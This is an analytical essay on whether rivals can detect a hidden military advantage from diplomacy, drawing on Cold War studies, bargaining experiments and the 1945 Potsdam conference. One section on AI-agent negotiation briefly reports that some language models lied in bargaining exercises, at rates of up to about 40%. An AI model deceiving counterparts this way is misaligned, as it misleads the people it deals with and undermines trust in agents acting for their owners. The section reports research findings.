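The talks before the 1991 ground war against Iraq show how an observer could learn about an opponent's resolve without learning about its capability. Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which would have forced Iraq to abandon much of its equipment. Trager reasons, as he does about Austria's demand in 1859, that Iraq could infer that the Americans would fight over the difference. Nothing in the timetable indicated that American forces would come through the western desert, where Iraq did not expect them.

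### What worried the White House during the Berlin crisis

Trager counted the reasons officials gave for their beliefs. Katagiri and Min instead looked for the kinds of Soviet behaviour that preceded or accompanied changes in American beliefs. They studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin.

They collected more than 18,000 documents:

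- 3,977 State Department documents, mainly telegrams, for what Soviet officials said in private
- 10,715 translations of broadcasts and press releases, for what the Soviet and East German governments said in public
- 3,726 White House documents, for what American officials thought

Katagiri and Min divided these into passages of about 300 words and classified some 1,900 of them by hand. They looked for willingness to use force over Berlin in the Soviet statements, and for American concern about it in the White House documents. They then trained a statistical model to classify the other 35,000 or so passages. For Soviet actions, they went through *New York Times* reports and found 91 hostile events. These included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests, but in 81 of them Soviet or East German forces stopped or held military convoys and transports.

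The measure of American concern averaged about 2.5 White House documents a week. In the models that counted only statements by senior Soviet officials, one additional hostile act eventually raised it by 12% to 15%, and one additional private threat by 5% to 8%. Public threats had no statistically detectable effect.

This fits poorly with the theory that leaders make threats credible by making them in public, where backing down would be embarrassing. Katagiri and Min think public threats are less effective because they are noisier. A public speech has to satisfy allies and voters or party members as well as the adversary, and the adversary's officials have very little time to work out which parts were meant for them. For example, only 13 of the 172 US National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

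The study infers cause from timing. If private threats and White House worries rose in the same week, the model treats the threats as a cause of the worries, although something else could have caused both. The study also measures how worried American officials were, but doesn't test whether they had judged Khrushchev correctly.

The study also covers only resolve. Katagiri and Min say that American officials understood Soviet capabilities much better than Soviet intentions, because weapons are easier to spy on. This was not always true even in the years they studied, which began during the "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

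### Leaders and intelligence services notice different things

The White House also contained more than one observer. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compares three accounts of how states judge an adversary's intentions. In the first, observers look at actions that do not involve its weapons, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. In the second, they look at its military capabilities. In Yarhi-Milo's own account, the "selective attention thesis", what observers look at depends on who they are.

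Keren Yarhi-Milo examined archival records of how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Leaders gave a lot of weight to vivid information, including their own impressions from meetings. Intelligence services paid more attention to the adversary's military inventory, which they were already organised to count.

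The intelligence services in these cases inferred intentions from capabilities, but an observer trying to detect a hidden lead has to reason in the opposite direction. Their method would also do badly against a well-hidden lead, because analysts who don't know about a weapon will underestimate the adversary's strength and may then underestimate its ambitions too.

Leaders who trust their impressions might notice a change in a counterpart's manner that would not appear in any inventory of weapons. But they would have to connect the change with a weapon they have never heard of, when greater resolve or better sleep would explain it equally well.

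### Does willingness to talk show weakness?

The decision to negotiate at all may seem to reveal a side's strength or weakness, especially in a war. Min finds that in wars between states, the two sides held no negotiations on about 83% of days. He thinks a major reason is that each side fears looking weak. When Fidel Castro privately proposed talks to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not take this as a sign of weakness.

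Min argues that it would be a mistake to infer weakness from a request for talks, because some belligerents negotiate without wanting an agreement. In what he calls insincere negotiations, they use the talks to improve their position for fighting once the talks fail.

The same offer to talk can therefore come from a state that is losing or from one that is preparing to attack. Pressure from other countries can also lead a state to negotiate, in which case its participation is weak evidence of how the war is going. Min expects belligerents to decide whether to talk partly from what they have already learned in the fighting. Observers, too, may learn more from the fighting than from negotiating behaviour. A state that has used its secret weapon in battle has given its enemy much stronger evidence of its strength than it could give by refusing to talk.

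### Who reports on a rival's strength?

These studies all focus mainly on intentions and resolve. There is much less research on how officials infer capability from diplomacy. Fearon looked for leaders who lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because an opponent was unexpectedly firm, but found no clear case. This may be partly because governments have different people judge intentions and capability.

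In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) examined what advisers told American presidents in 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's. He used records of meetings the president attended and memos the president received, which contained 5,404 contributions by 176 speakers.

Schub classified 475 passages by hand as military or political. Military passages discussed the size, quality and location of an adversary's forces, while political passages discussed its domestic politics, its resolve or the difficulty of turning a victory into a political result. An algorithm trained on these passages then scored each department in each crisis from 0 (most military) to 1 (most political). In tests, the algorithm classified 88% of passages correctly.

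State Department officials scored 0.16 higher on average than officials from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff facing the same crisis. The difference was sometimes much larger. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, defence officials talked about air strikes and mining harbours and scored 0.35, while State Department officials talked about how the Soviet Union and North Korea would react and scored 0.89.

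Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". They made up 5.6% of State Department officials' words and 5.0% of everyone else's. The gap was wider when each department kept to its own subject. State Department officials discussing politics used about 38% more of these words than defence officials discussing military matters.

Schub thinks diplomats sound less certain mostly because political facts are harder to observe than military ones. His evidence is against the more obvious explanation, that diplomats are cautious people who dislike force. In nearly half of the crises, civilian officials from State and Defense recommended much the same thing. Defense was more aggressive in 30% and State in 25%.

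That is true on average, but a hidden lead is an exception because it is a military fact that outsiders cannot observe. Schub allows for such exceptions, noting that states can keep military information secret. In those cases, defence officials' usual confidence in their estimates would be misplaced.

The division of labour also makes it harder to connect a rival's posture with a secret weapon. The diplomats who notice that a rival has become firmer are specialists in its politics, so they are likely to look for a political explanation. They will usually be right to do so, given how rare hidden leads are in the Bayes example. The defence officials who might think of a weapon are less likely to have followed the talks closely.

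In *Are You Certain?*, a study of 44 American crises, Schub finds that leaders and advisers are most prone to claim more precision than their information supports when they exclude the officials who run diplomacy or when the leader has no combat experience.

### Inferring secret weapons from propaganda

In one well-known case, analysts inferred an adversary's secret capability from its propaganda rather than from negotiations. They studied German broadcasts for the US Federal Communications Commission during the Second World War. The political scientist Alexander George examined their methods in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955) and in a book, *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). According to a CIA-held review of the book, George could check their inferences against German wartime documents. Most of those he could score were right.

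From 1943, Nazi leaders told the German public that new weapons would soon take revenge for Allied bombing. In a famous forecast, British analysts concluded that this promise was based on a real weapon and was not just an attempt to keep up morale. From what they knew of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, they thought he would avoid raising false hopes, because the public's eventual disappointment would leave him with a worse problem than before.

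The analysts estimated the date of the attacks in a similar way. They assumed Goebbels would not want to make promises too long before he could keep them, so they took the threats as a sign that the attacks were not far off. When the threats died down for a while, they inferred that something had delayed the weapons. They were right about the weapon and roughly right about the timing. The first V-1 flying bombs hit England in June 1944.

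This inference was stronger than one from firmness in talks. States without a secret weapon are often firm, but the analysts had a specific reason to think that Goebbels would seldom make such promises without one. In Jervis's terms, the promises were signals that came close to being an index, because Goebbels could say whatever he liked to the Allies but could not keep disappointing his own audience without consequences.

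This is only one case, and people remember it because the analysts succeeded. Britain also had aerial photographs and agents' reports, and had bombed the German research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, so it did not need the propaganda to know that something was coming. Most importantly, the analysts had promises to interpret only because German leaders wanted their own public to hear about the weapons.

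## What do experiments and records of real deals show?

The British analysts who studied German propaganda could check their forecast once the V-1 appeared, but in most negotiations observers never learn the least the other side would have accepted. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each bargainer knows. They can then see whether people with a secret bargain differently, and whether anyone could tell that they had one.

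### Dividing a sum that only one side knows

In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (1991), Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher had pairs of people bargain over how to divide a sum of money. One player knew the size of the sum, while the other knew only how likely each possible size was. A failure to agree counts as a strike, because the game resembles a wage dispute in which the firm knows its profits and the union does not.

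The game resembles bargaining with a hidden war payoff. A player with a small pie has little to gain from a deal, and so does a state that expects to do well in a war. In the one-offer example, a strong A had a war payoff of 0.7 and could gain at most 0.3 by settling, while a weak A could gain up to 0.7. The strong A therefore corresponds to an informed player with a pie of 0.3, and the weak A to one with a pie of 0.7.

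In these experiments, a strike leaves the uninformed player with the same amount whatever the size of the pie, whereas B does worse in a war against a strong A than against a weak one. The experiments are therefore better evidence about hidden resolve than about hidden capability.

As in the one-offer example, the uninformed player chooses between a safe demand and a gamble. If the pie is equally likely to be $2 or $6, and a strike leaves both players with nothing, demanding almost $6 yields about $3 on average. That is more than the safe demand of almost $2, so the player gambles and small pies end in strikes. If the pie is equally likely to be $4 or $6, the safe demand of almost $4 is better. In general, the gamble is better if the probability of the large pie is greater than the small pie divided by the large one.

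Forsythe and colleagues compared games where strikes could be efficient in this sense with games where they could not. The distinction was very helpful in explaining when strikes happened. But the players differed a good deal in altruism and attitudes to risk, so a low offer could come from someone with a small pie or from someone selfish.

The same theory applies to real strikes. A firm with high profits loses more from a stoppage and should settle early, so a union should lower its wage demands as a strike goes on. Strikes should also be more common where outsiders find it hard to judge what a firm can afford. In 1987 the economist McConnell found more strikes where producer prices varied more, as the theory predicts, but no significant link between strikes and variation in forecasts of those prices.

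### Ten seconds to divide up to six dollars

In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) ran a larger version with six possible pies, from $1 to $6. They recruited 110 people at two universities in California, with an average age of 21. Each pair had ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player would get. Both players clicked on a scale to show their positions, and they had a deal if these matched for 1.5 seconds. If they ran out of time, both got nothing.

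After each round the players learned the true size of the pie, and the computer gave them new partners. Everyone played 120 rounds in the same role, and the analysis covers 6,432 games.

If players wanted to split every pie equally, the informed player would gain by understating its size. With a $6 pie, an informed player keeps $3 by being honest, but $3.50 by acting as if the pie were $5 and handing over $2.50. Honesty is worthwhile only if $5 pies lead to a deal at most six times in seven, since 6/7 × $3.50 = $3. Repeating this step for each smaller pie gives a deal rate of at most two in seven for a $1 pie.

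The players could instead avoid strikes over the larger pies by giving the uninformed player $2 whether the pie is $4, $5 or $6. The informed player then gains nothing by pretending that a $6 pie is a $4 one. The table compares both predictions with what happened.

| Pie | Deals, if all splits are equal | Deals, if large pies never cause strikes | Deals in the experiment | Uninformed player's average share of a deal |
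|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

The players with the least to gain from a deal gave up less and failed to agree more often, which is the pattern in Banks's theorem. This pattern appeared even though the players could make and withdraw offers whenever they liked.

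However, being in a strong position did not make a player believable. Informed players with a $1 pie could not convince their partners that there was so little to share, and when they did reach a deal, they kept only 37 cents on average.

The strikes over $6 pies are also hard to explain, since both predictions put the strike rate at zero and it was 19%. Camerer and colleagues point to earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others, in which 10% to 20% of games ended in disagreement although theory gave no reason for it. Many of those players disagreed about which split was fair, each favouring the one that paid them more. An observer should therefore expect some talks to fail even when nobody is hiding anything.

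### How much did the offers reveal?

The uninformed player's share rose by about 30 cents on average for every extra dollar in the pie, and by only 18 cents per dollar for pies between $4 and $6. It would have risen by 50 cents per dollar if informed players had revealed the size of the pie and split it equally, and not at all if they had hidden the size perfectly.

Some of that rise would occur even if the uninformed players had worked nothing out. Someone with a $1 pie has no reason to agree to pay $2, whatever the other player believes, so the only deals left are for small payments. As in the models of war, observers can infer strength partly from who refuses a deal.

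Opening offers were a mixed clue to the size of the pie. Half of the informed players' openings fell between $0.40 and $1.40. When Camerer and colleagues compared games with the same pie, uninformed players got about 40 cents more in a deal when the opening offer was $1 higher. So the opening reflected something besides the pie, such as the informed player's generosity or plan, and an observer who saw only the offer could not separate that from the effect of the pie's size.

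Timing was informative too, because players reached deals sooner when the pie was larger, although more than half of all deals came in the last two seconds. Fey and Kenkel's model of war has no such delay. In the experiment, waiting brought the players closer to a deadline at which both would lose everything, and a player with a $6 pie had more to lose than one with a $1 pie.

### A program that predicts breakdown

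Camerer and colleagues tested whether an observer who does not know the size of the pie could tell that talks are about to fail. They trained a statistical model on 34 features of the bargaining, such as the gap between the two positions, the time since anyone had moved and which player had moved first. They trained it on seven of their eight sessions, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each session had been used as the test.

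After the first two seconds, the model predicted strikes about as well as a model that used only the size of the pie. A model that used both kinds of information did better than either.

The informed player's current offer and the gap between the two positions were the most useful features for predicting the result, but the players' opening positions still helped near the deadline. A deal was more likely when the informed player changed position often. It was less likely when each player had settled on a different natural-looking amount, such as half of a $4 pie and half of a $6 pie.

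The gain from adding these features to the size of the pie means that some strikes had more to do with how two people bargained than with how much they had to share. An analyst looking for hidden strength who explained every breakdown by the size of the pie would be wrong about those games and could not tell which ones they were.

The predictions might also stop working if bargainers knew about them. Camerer and colleagues point out that players who knew which behaviour led to strikes should change it. A state trying to hide something has even more reason to change the behaviour its rivals are watching.

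### What can bystanders and listeners learn?

States also watch one another's negotiations with third parties. *Learning from Strike* describes an experiment in which bargainers could see how earlier negotiations had ended. Strikes became less common because people revised their claims after seeing those outcomes. But where people cared about fairness, seeing the outcomes but not the bargaining behind them did not reduce uncertainty enough to guarantee better results. A diplomat who can read another country's treaty but not the rejected drafts has the same problem.

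An unequal treaty is also weak evidence that one side was stronger. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports an experiment that varied who knew the amount being divided. Outcomes were more unequal when only one side knew it than when both did, and most unequal when neither did.

People seem to reveal more in conversation than the theory allows. Camerer and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which both sides had secrets. People reached agreement more often than theory predicts when they could talk face to face or exchange messages freely, but the theory's predictions were surprisingly accurate when each side could make only a single offer.

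That does not mean that people can see through one another. Psychologists have repeatedly asked people to judge whether a speaker is lying, and most do only slightly better than chance. A leader who comes away from a summit sure that the other side is bluffing, or is not, may be placing too much trust in an impression. (These tests usually involve strangers telling unimportant lies, though, and a leader with a secret weapon could be confident without lying at all.)

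### Does a better alternative show in the bargaining?

Researchers can also study hidden strength by changing what a bargainer gets without a deal. In *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019) studied a laboratory version of a legislature, where a proposer needs just enough votes to pass a plan and can save money by choosing partners who will settle for little. In simple settings, where outside options directly determined bargaining power, people found and exploited the weak partners.

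Researchers have recently run many experiments in which AI agents, programs built on large language models, negotiate by exchanging messages. Like a war payoff, a seller's cost or a buyer's budget sets the worst terms the agent should accept. The other agent usually does not know that cost or budget.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran 100 bargaining games in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro played against a copy of itself. They gave sellers costs between 20 and 40 and buyers a maximum price between 60 and 80. Sellers with quite different costs tended to open at the same few prices, especially 50. Final prices correlated strongly with opening prices, at about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

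The sellers were pooling, in game theory terms, but apparently out of habit rather than strategy. A buyer who heard an opening price of 50 would have learned little about the seller's cost.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that a buyer's hidden budget did affect the price. They gave buying agents budgets ranging from 20% below a product's wholesale cost to 20% above its retail price, and told all of them to get the lowest price they could. Agents with smaller budgets compromised less readily and got significantly larger discounts on the same products, although the seller had not been told the budget.

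These results are compatible, because bargainers can make similar first offers and then concede at different speeds. If they do, an observer would learn more from the later rounds than from the first offer. But the two experiments used different models and looked at different sides of the bargain, so they do not establish that bargainers behave this way.

A larger experiment suggests that hidden information can matter much less than how patient each side is. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. They gave the buyer private information about demand for a product and told both agents how much each would lose from delay. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the gains. The buyer's private information, the models' general ability and who proposed first together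 accounted for the other 10%.

Those percentages depend on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, so a bigger secret could have had a larger effect. Still, the result fits Muthoo's example of the desperate house buyer.

A party that learns the other side's limit may not make good use of it. In an early test with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, found that telling the buyer the seller's cost greatly reduced the seller's advantage from making the first offer, except where the gap between cost and value was large. But *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites Miceli-Barone and colleagues' finding that AI bargainers frequently fail to exploit a limit they know. A rival that doesn't react may therefore still know the other side's limit.

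### When one side simply negotiates better

Several well-known experiments with AI agents test differences in negotiating skill. One party has a more capable negotiator but no better alternative if the talks fail, so these experiments cannot show whether a hidden outside option changes behaviour. They do show how easily skill could be mistaken for a stronger bargaining position, and whether the people disadvantaged by the skill gap notice it.

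Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, for up to 30 rounds. Some models got much better deals than others. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that weaker buying agents paid around 2% more, and weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit, compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

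The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator in the test, was the seller, the average discounts of the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller. Newer models have since replaced all nine that were tested, so the exact figures are out of date.

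Skill still affects bargaining outcomes with newer models. For *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models had to divide items, negotiate treaties or agree on a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Gaps in capability disrupted the treaty negotiations least. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably get it better terms.

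General ability does not fully predict bargaining results, though. When Liang and Xu had models play against copies of themselves on the same economic problem, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. An observer who saw one buyer get 70% and another 40% might well suspect that the first had a better alternative, when the only difference was in how the models bargained.

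Negotiators can also get similar results by behaving differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with AI agents in a trading game. The AI agents achieved 62% of the possible surplus and the people 59%, but people and GPT-4o agents used very different strategies.

Negotiators also differ in honesty. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exercises from a business school course, where GPT-5 matched or beat trained students. Lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 34% for GPT-5.2, but below 10% for some of xAI's models. The credibility of a claim about a better alternative therefore depends partly on which negotiator makes it.

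### Would the losing side notice?

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a market it set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without checking back. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and the employees exchanged the goods agreed in one of them, where the Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

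In two of the other copies, each employee had an even chance of getting a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent instead of the more capable Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The employees rated the deals without knowing which model had made them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

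Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred the one with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this because, with only 28 people, even a 19 to 9 split would not have been statistically significant. The fairness ratings are better evidence, but they come from colleagues who volunteered and traded mostly cheap goods.

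In the same experiment, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. Once Anthropic took those prices into account, aggressive instructions had no significant effect, and they did not help buyers either. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

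So an aggressive agent in this market was more likely to have an owner who wanted a high price, but its manner didn't indicate whether the owner had another buyer waiting.

### From students and strangers to states

The stakes in these experiments were as small as six dollars, far below those of a war. Small stakes may make people more willing to refuse an unfair offer, since they lose little by refusing, and may also make them careless. Either effect would add breakdowns unrelated to private information, so the breakdown rates in these experiments should not be applied to diplomatic crises.

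In other ways the laboratory makes detection too easy. The uninformed players in Camerer and colleagues' experiment knew that there were six possible pies, and they saw the right answer after each of 120 rounds. A government facing a weapon it has never imagined has no such list and no such practice, and its opponent has secrets, a reputation and a domestic audience.

But governments have more evidence than ten seconds of cursor movements. Camerer and colleagues expect that words, facial expressions and longer negotiations would improve their predictions, and they treat their results as a lower bound. Diplomats may also have known their counterparts for years and so have an idea of what their normal behaviour looks like, whereas Camerer's players met a new, anonymous partner each time.

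The most important difference is that an informed player with a $1 pie would have liked to prove it and would have lost nothing by doing so, whereas a state may want to keep its weapon secret. To test whether a strong side pretends to be weak, an experimenter would have to let the uninformed player prepare for a breakdown after seeing the other player's demand, as B can by arming in Slantchev's model.

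## Did the atomic bomb change how the United States bargained in 1945?

In July 1945 the United States gained an enormous secret advantage just before a major negotiation. It tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July. The next day President Harry Truman, the British prime minister Winston Churchill and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin opened a conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin, on the future of Germany and eastern Europe. Their officials kept minutes, so historians can compare what the Americans asked for at different stages.

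Some American officials had expected the bomb to help them in such talks. In May, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought it would be the "master card" of American diplomacy, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents. On 6 June he and Truman agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on settling disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

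### How the news reached Potsdam

On 16 July Stimson, who was in Germany, received a telegram disguised as a report on a medical operation. It said the results already exceeded expectations. He told Truman at once and Churchill the next day. According to Atomic Archive's *Reports on Trinity*, early measurements suggested an explosion equal to more than 5,000 tons of TNT.

A full report from General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, arrived on 21 July. Groves now put the explosion at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He described a fireball brighter than several suns at midday and glass breaking 125 miles away, and he no longer thought the Pentagon was safe from attack. Stimson read the whole report to Truman and to James Byrnes, the Secretary of State. Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman was "tremendously pepped up" by the report and that Truman said it gave him "an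 entirely new feeling of confidence".

By 21 July, Truman had known for five days that the bomb worked. That day he learned from a report that it was far more powerful than the first measurements had suggested, and what the explosion had been like. Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders weigh vivid information heavily may help explain why the report affected him so much.

At about 4:30 that afternoon Stimson took the report to Churchill, who began reading but had to stop a few minutes before the three leaders' five o'clock meeting. The diary entry appears in TimeGhost's *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)*, which reproduces the official American record.

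### What Churchill noticed

According to the *Department of State Minutes* (1945), Truman opposed Stalin on two main issues that evening. Stalin wanted the United States to recognise the governments of Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, which had fought on Germany's side. Truman said it would do so only when those countries were "established on a proper basis".

The other issue was Poland, which Stalin had allowed to take over a large part of eastern Germany. Truman objected that Stalin had in effect given another country an occupation zone without consulting the Allies. When Stalin said that no Germans were left there, Truman replied that nine million Germans were a lot. He ended the discussion by saying that they had apparently reached an impasse.

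Churchill finished reading Groves's report the next morning and told Stimson, "Now I know what happened to Truman yesterday. I couldn't understand it." He said that Truman had arrived at the meeting a changed man, had told the Russians "just where they got on and off" and had generally bossed the whole meeting. Stimson recorded the conversation in his diary, and the State Department later printed the entry.

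Stimson's record of Churchill's remark is unusually good evidence that Truman's manner changed, because Stimson wrote it down the same day, before either of them knew how the conference would end. If Churchill's account is right, he also noticed the change before he had an explanation for it.

It is much weaker evidence that a rival could have detected the bomb. Churchill had known since 17 July that the test had succeeded, had discussed it with Truman over lunch on 18 July, and had read part of Groves's report just before the meeting. But he could not explain Truman's behaviour until he had read the rest. An observer who had never heard of the bomb would have had much less information.

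Churchill may also have been wrong about why Truman was firm. He told Stimson that the report had made him feel the same way, and that he was now inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. He may have assumed that the report that excited him had also made Truman firm.

### American positions before and after the report

If the report changed what the United States wanted, American positions should differ before and after 21 July. The earlier positions appear in the notes of Thompson, an American official (*Thompson Minutes*), and in Truman's letters and diary.

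| Issue | Before Groves's report arrived | At the meeting on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's western border | Truman takes Germany's 1937 borders as the starting point and wants to decide Germany's future first | Truman insists on the agreed occupation zones and leaves the border to a peace conference |
| Polish elections | Truman hopes Poland will hold the free elections promised at the Yalta conference | Truman wants a free press to report the elections, then accepts Stalin's wording |
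| Governments of Germany's former allies | The United States submits a policy paper on the first day | Truman refuses to recognise the governments as they stand |
| Reparations | Truman says the United States will not pay them | Truman says the United States expects to receive none and wants to avoid paying |

The United States did not obviously reverse its position on any of these issues. Its refusal to recognise the Balkan governments is the hardest to trace back to the paper from the first day, because Stalin was trying to amend a new American proposal dated 21 July.

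The argument over Poland was sharper on 21 July partly because the subject had changed. On 18 July the leaders discussed what "Germany" should mean, and Stalin agreed to start from the 1937 borders. Three days later they were discussing land the Poles had already occupied.

Truman had also been firm before he saw the report. On 20 July 1945 he wrote to his wife that at the previous day's meeting he had "told 'em where to get off and they got off". He added that he had to make it plain at least once a day that "Santa Claus is dead". Churchill used almost the same expression about the meeting on 21 July.

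Truman already knew about the successful test when he wrote that letter, so it cannot show how he would have behaved without the bomb. His diary, published in American Heritage's *Truman At Potsdam*, contains some earlier evidence. On 7 July, nine days before the test, he wrote that he was giving nothing away except to save starving people. He and Byrnes had also agreed that American interests should come first on reparations. His position on that issue, at least, did not depend on knowing that the bomb worked.

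Experience may explain some of the change in Truman's manner. He had been president for only three months, and this was his first conference with Stalin and Churchill, but by 21 July he had chaired four full sessions. He was also impatient, and apparently forceful, before the report arrived that day. On 18 July he wrote that he had "banged" three agenda items through, much to Churchill's surprise, and that he was not going to stay all summer listening to speeches.

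The minutes do not fully support Churchill's claim that Truman bossed the meeting. Truman accepted Stalin's wording on the Polish elections so readily that Churchill asked whether he was content with it. Truman also said he sympathized with Stalin's difficulties in governing captured territory. Churchill argued at length about food, coal and refugees, and Clement Attlee, who would soon replace him as prime minister, supported him.

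But the minutes are mostly summaries in indirect speech, so they preserve positions much better than tone. Truman could have said much the same things as before with far more confidence, and the note-taker would have written much the same words.

### What did the new confidence achieve?

According to Atomic Archive, the test stiffened Truman's resolve, and he refused Stalin's new demands in Turkey and the Mediterranean. The test may have had that effect, but his refusal does not show that he would have agreed to the demands without the bomb.

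Truman's confidence achieved little on Poland. On 25 July 1945 he wrote in his diary that he had stated his position for the fourth time, and on 30 July he called the border and reparations an impasse. In a letter to his wife on 31 July, he wrote that he had "an ace in the hole and another one showing", but admitted that the Poles would stay where they were unless the United States was willing to go to war again.

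According to minutes published by the State Department, the American proposals at the end of the Potsdam conference accepted interim Polish administration of the disputed territory, as part of a package that also covered reparations and the admission of new members to the United Nations. Truman formally maintained that only a peace conference could settle the border, but the Poles kept the land.

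The bomb greatly improved what the United States could do in a war, but Truman was not prepared to fight the Soviet Union over the Polish border. The bomb therefore gave him little leverage on that issue, just as a low outside bid gives the seller little leverage in Muthoo's house sale. Someone who saw only the final terms would have had little reason to suspect that the Americans had a revolutionary weapon.

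### Stalin did not need to read Truman's face

After the session on 24 July, Truman walked around the table to Stalin and told him about the weapon. No official record of the conversation has turned up, but the State Department collected four accounts from later memoirs. Truman remembered casually mentioning a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Byrnes remembered Truman saying he had told Stalin about a bomb and that the United States would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman does not call it an atomic bomb or ask for anything in return in any of the four accounts.

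Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, recorded Truman's impression that Stalin had no idea what he was talking about. Churchill watched from about five yards away to judge how Stalin took the news, and thought Stalin seemed delighted. Truman told Churchill that Stalin had not asked a single question.

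Burr notes that the Soviet Union already knew about the American project from spies in the United States and Britain, though it may not have known the specific plans for using the bomb. According to American Heritage's commentary, Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about the conversation, and Molotov offered to discuss it with Igor Kurchatov, who led Soviet atomic research. On 8 August Stalin told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union was working on the bomb too.

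Stalin therefore had a secret of his own on 24 July, which was how much he knew. Truman and Churchill were both looking for his reaction, and neither seems to have detected it. (Their memoirs may make them sound more certain than they were at the time, but all four accounts agree that Stalin showed little curiosity.)

Potsdam is also limited as evidence about hidden leads because Stalin already knew from espionage that the Americans were building a bomb. Nobody can say whether he would otherwise have inferred something like it from Truman's behaviour. Whether or not he noticed that Truman had become firmer on 21 July, he did not give way. He suggested leaving the Polish border question unsettled, which suited him because the Poles already held the disputed land.

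### The dispute over "atomic diplomacy"

Historians have argued since the 1960s about how much the United States used the bomb to pressure the Soviet Union. Gar Alperovitz, the best-known advocate of the view that it did, argues that Truman had other ways to end the war with Japan, such as promising that it could keep its emperor. He thinks concern about the Soviet Union influenced Truman and his advisers most.

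Part of Alperovitz's evidence is a diary entry by Joseph Davies, a former American ambassador to Moscow. On 21 May 1945 Truman told Davies that he wanted to put off the three-power conference until July, when scientists expected to have tested a bomb. Alperovitz takes this as a sign that Truman hoped the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position. Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, who disagree about much else, both deny that the date had anything to do with intimidating Stalin.

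If Alperovitz is right about the date, the bomb changed American bargaining before it existed, by causing a delay that Stalin could observe. But a new president might want a few more weeks for many reasons, so Stalin would have learned very little from the delay alone.

Barton Bernstein takes a middle position. He agrees that American officials expected the bomb to give them leverage over Moscow. But he thinks Truman inherited from Roosevelt the assumption that the United States would use the bomb against Japan, and never questioned it. He sees the effect on the Soviet Union as a bonus, not the main reason for using the bomb.

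Truman denied that the Soviet Union had influenced his decision to use the bomb. In a speech he drafted for a dinner in December 1945, he wrote that the decision "had nothing to do with Russia, or Britain or Germany". He could be expected to say this whether or not it was true, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks the speech misrepresents the decision in many ways.

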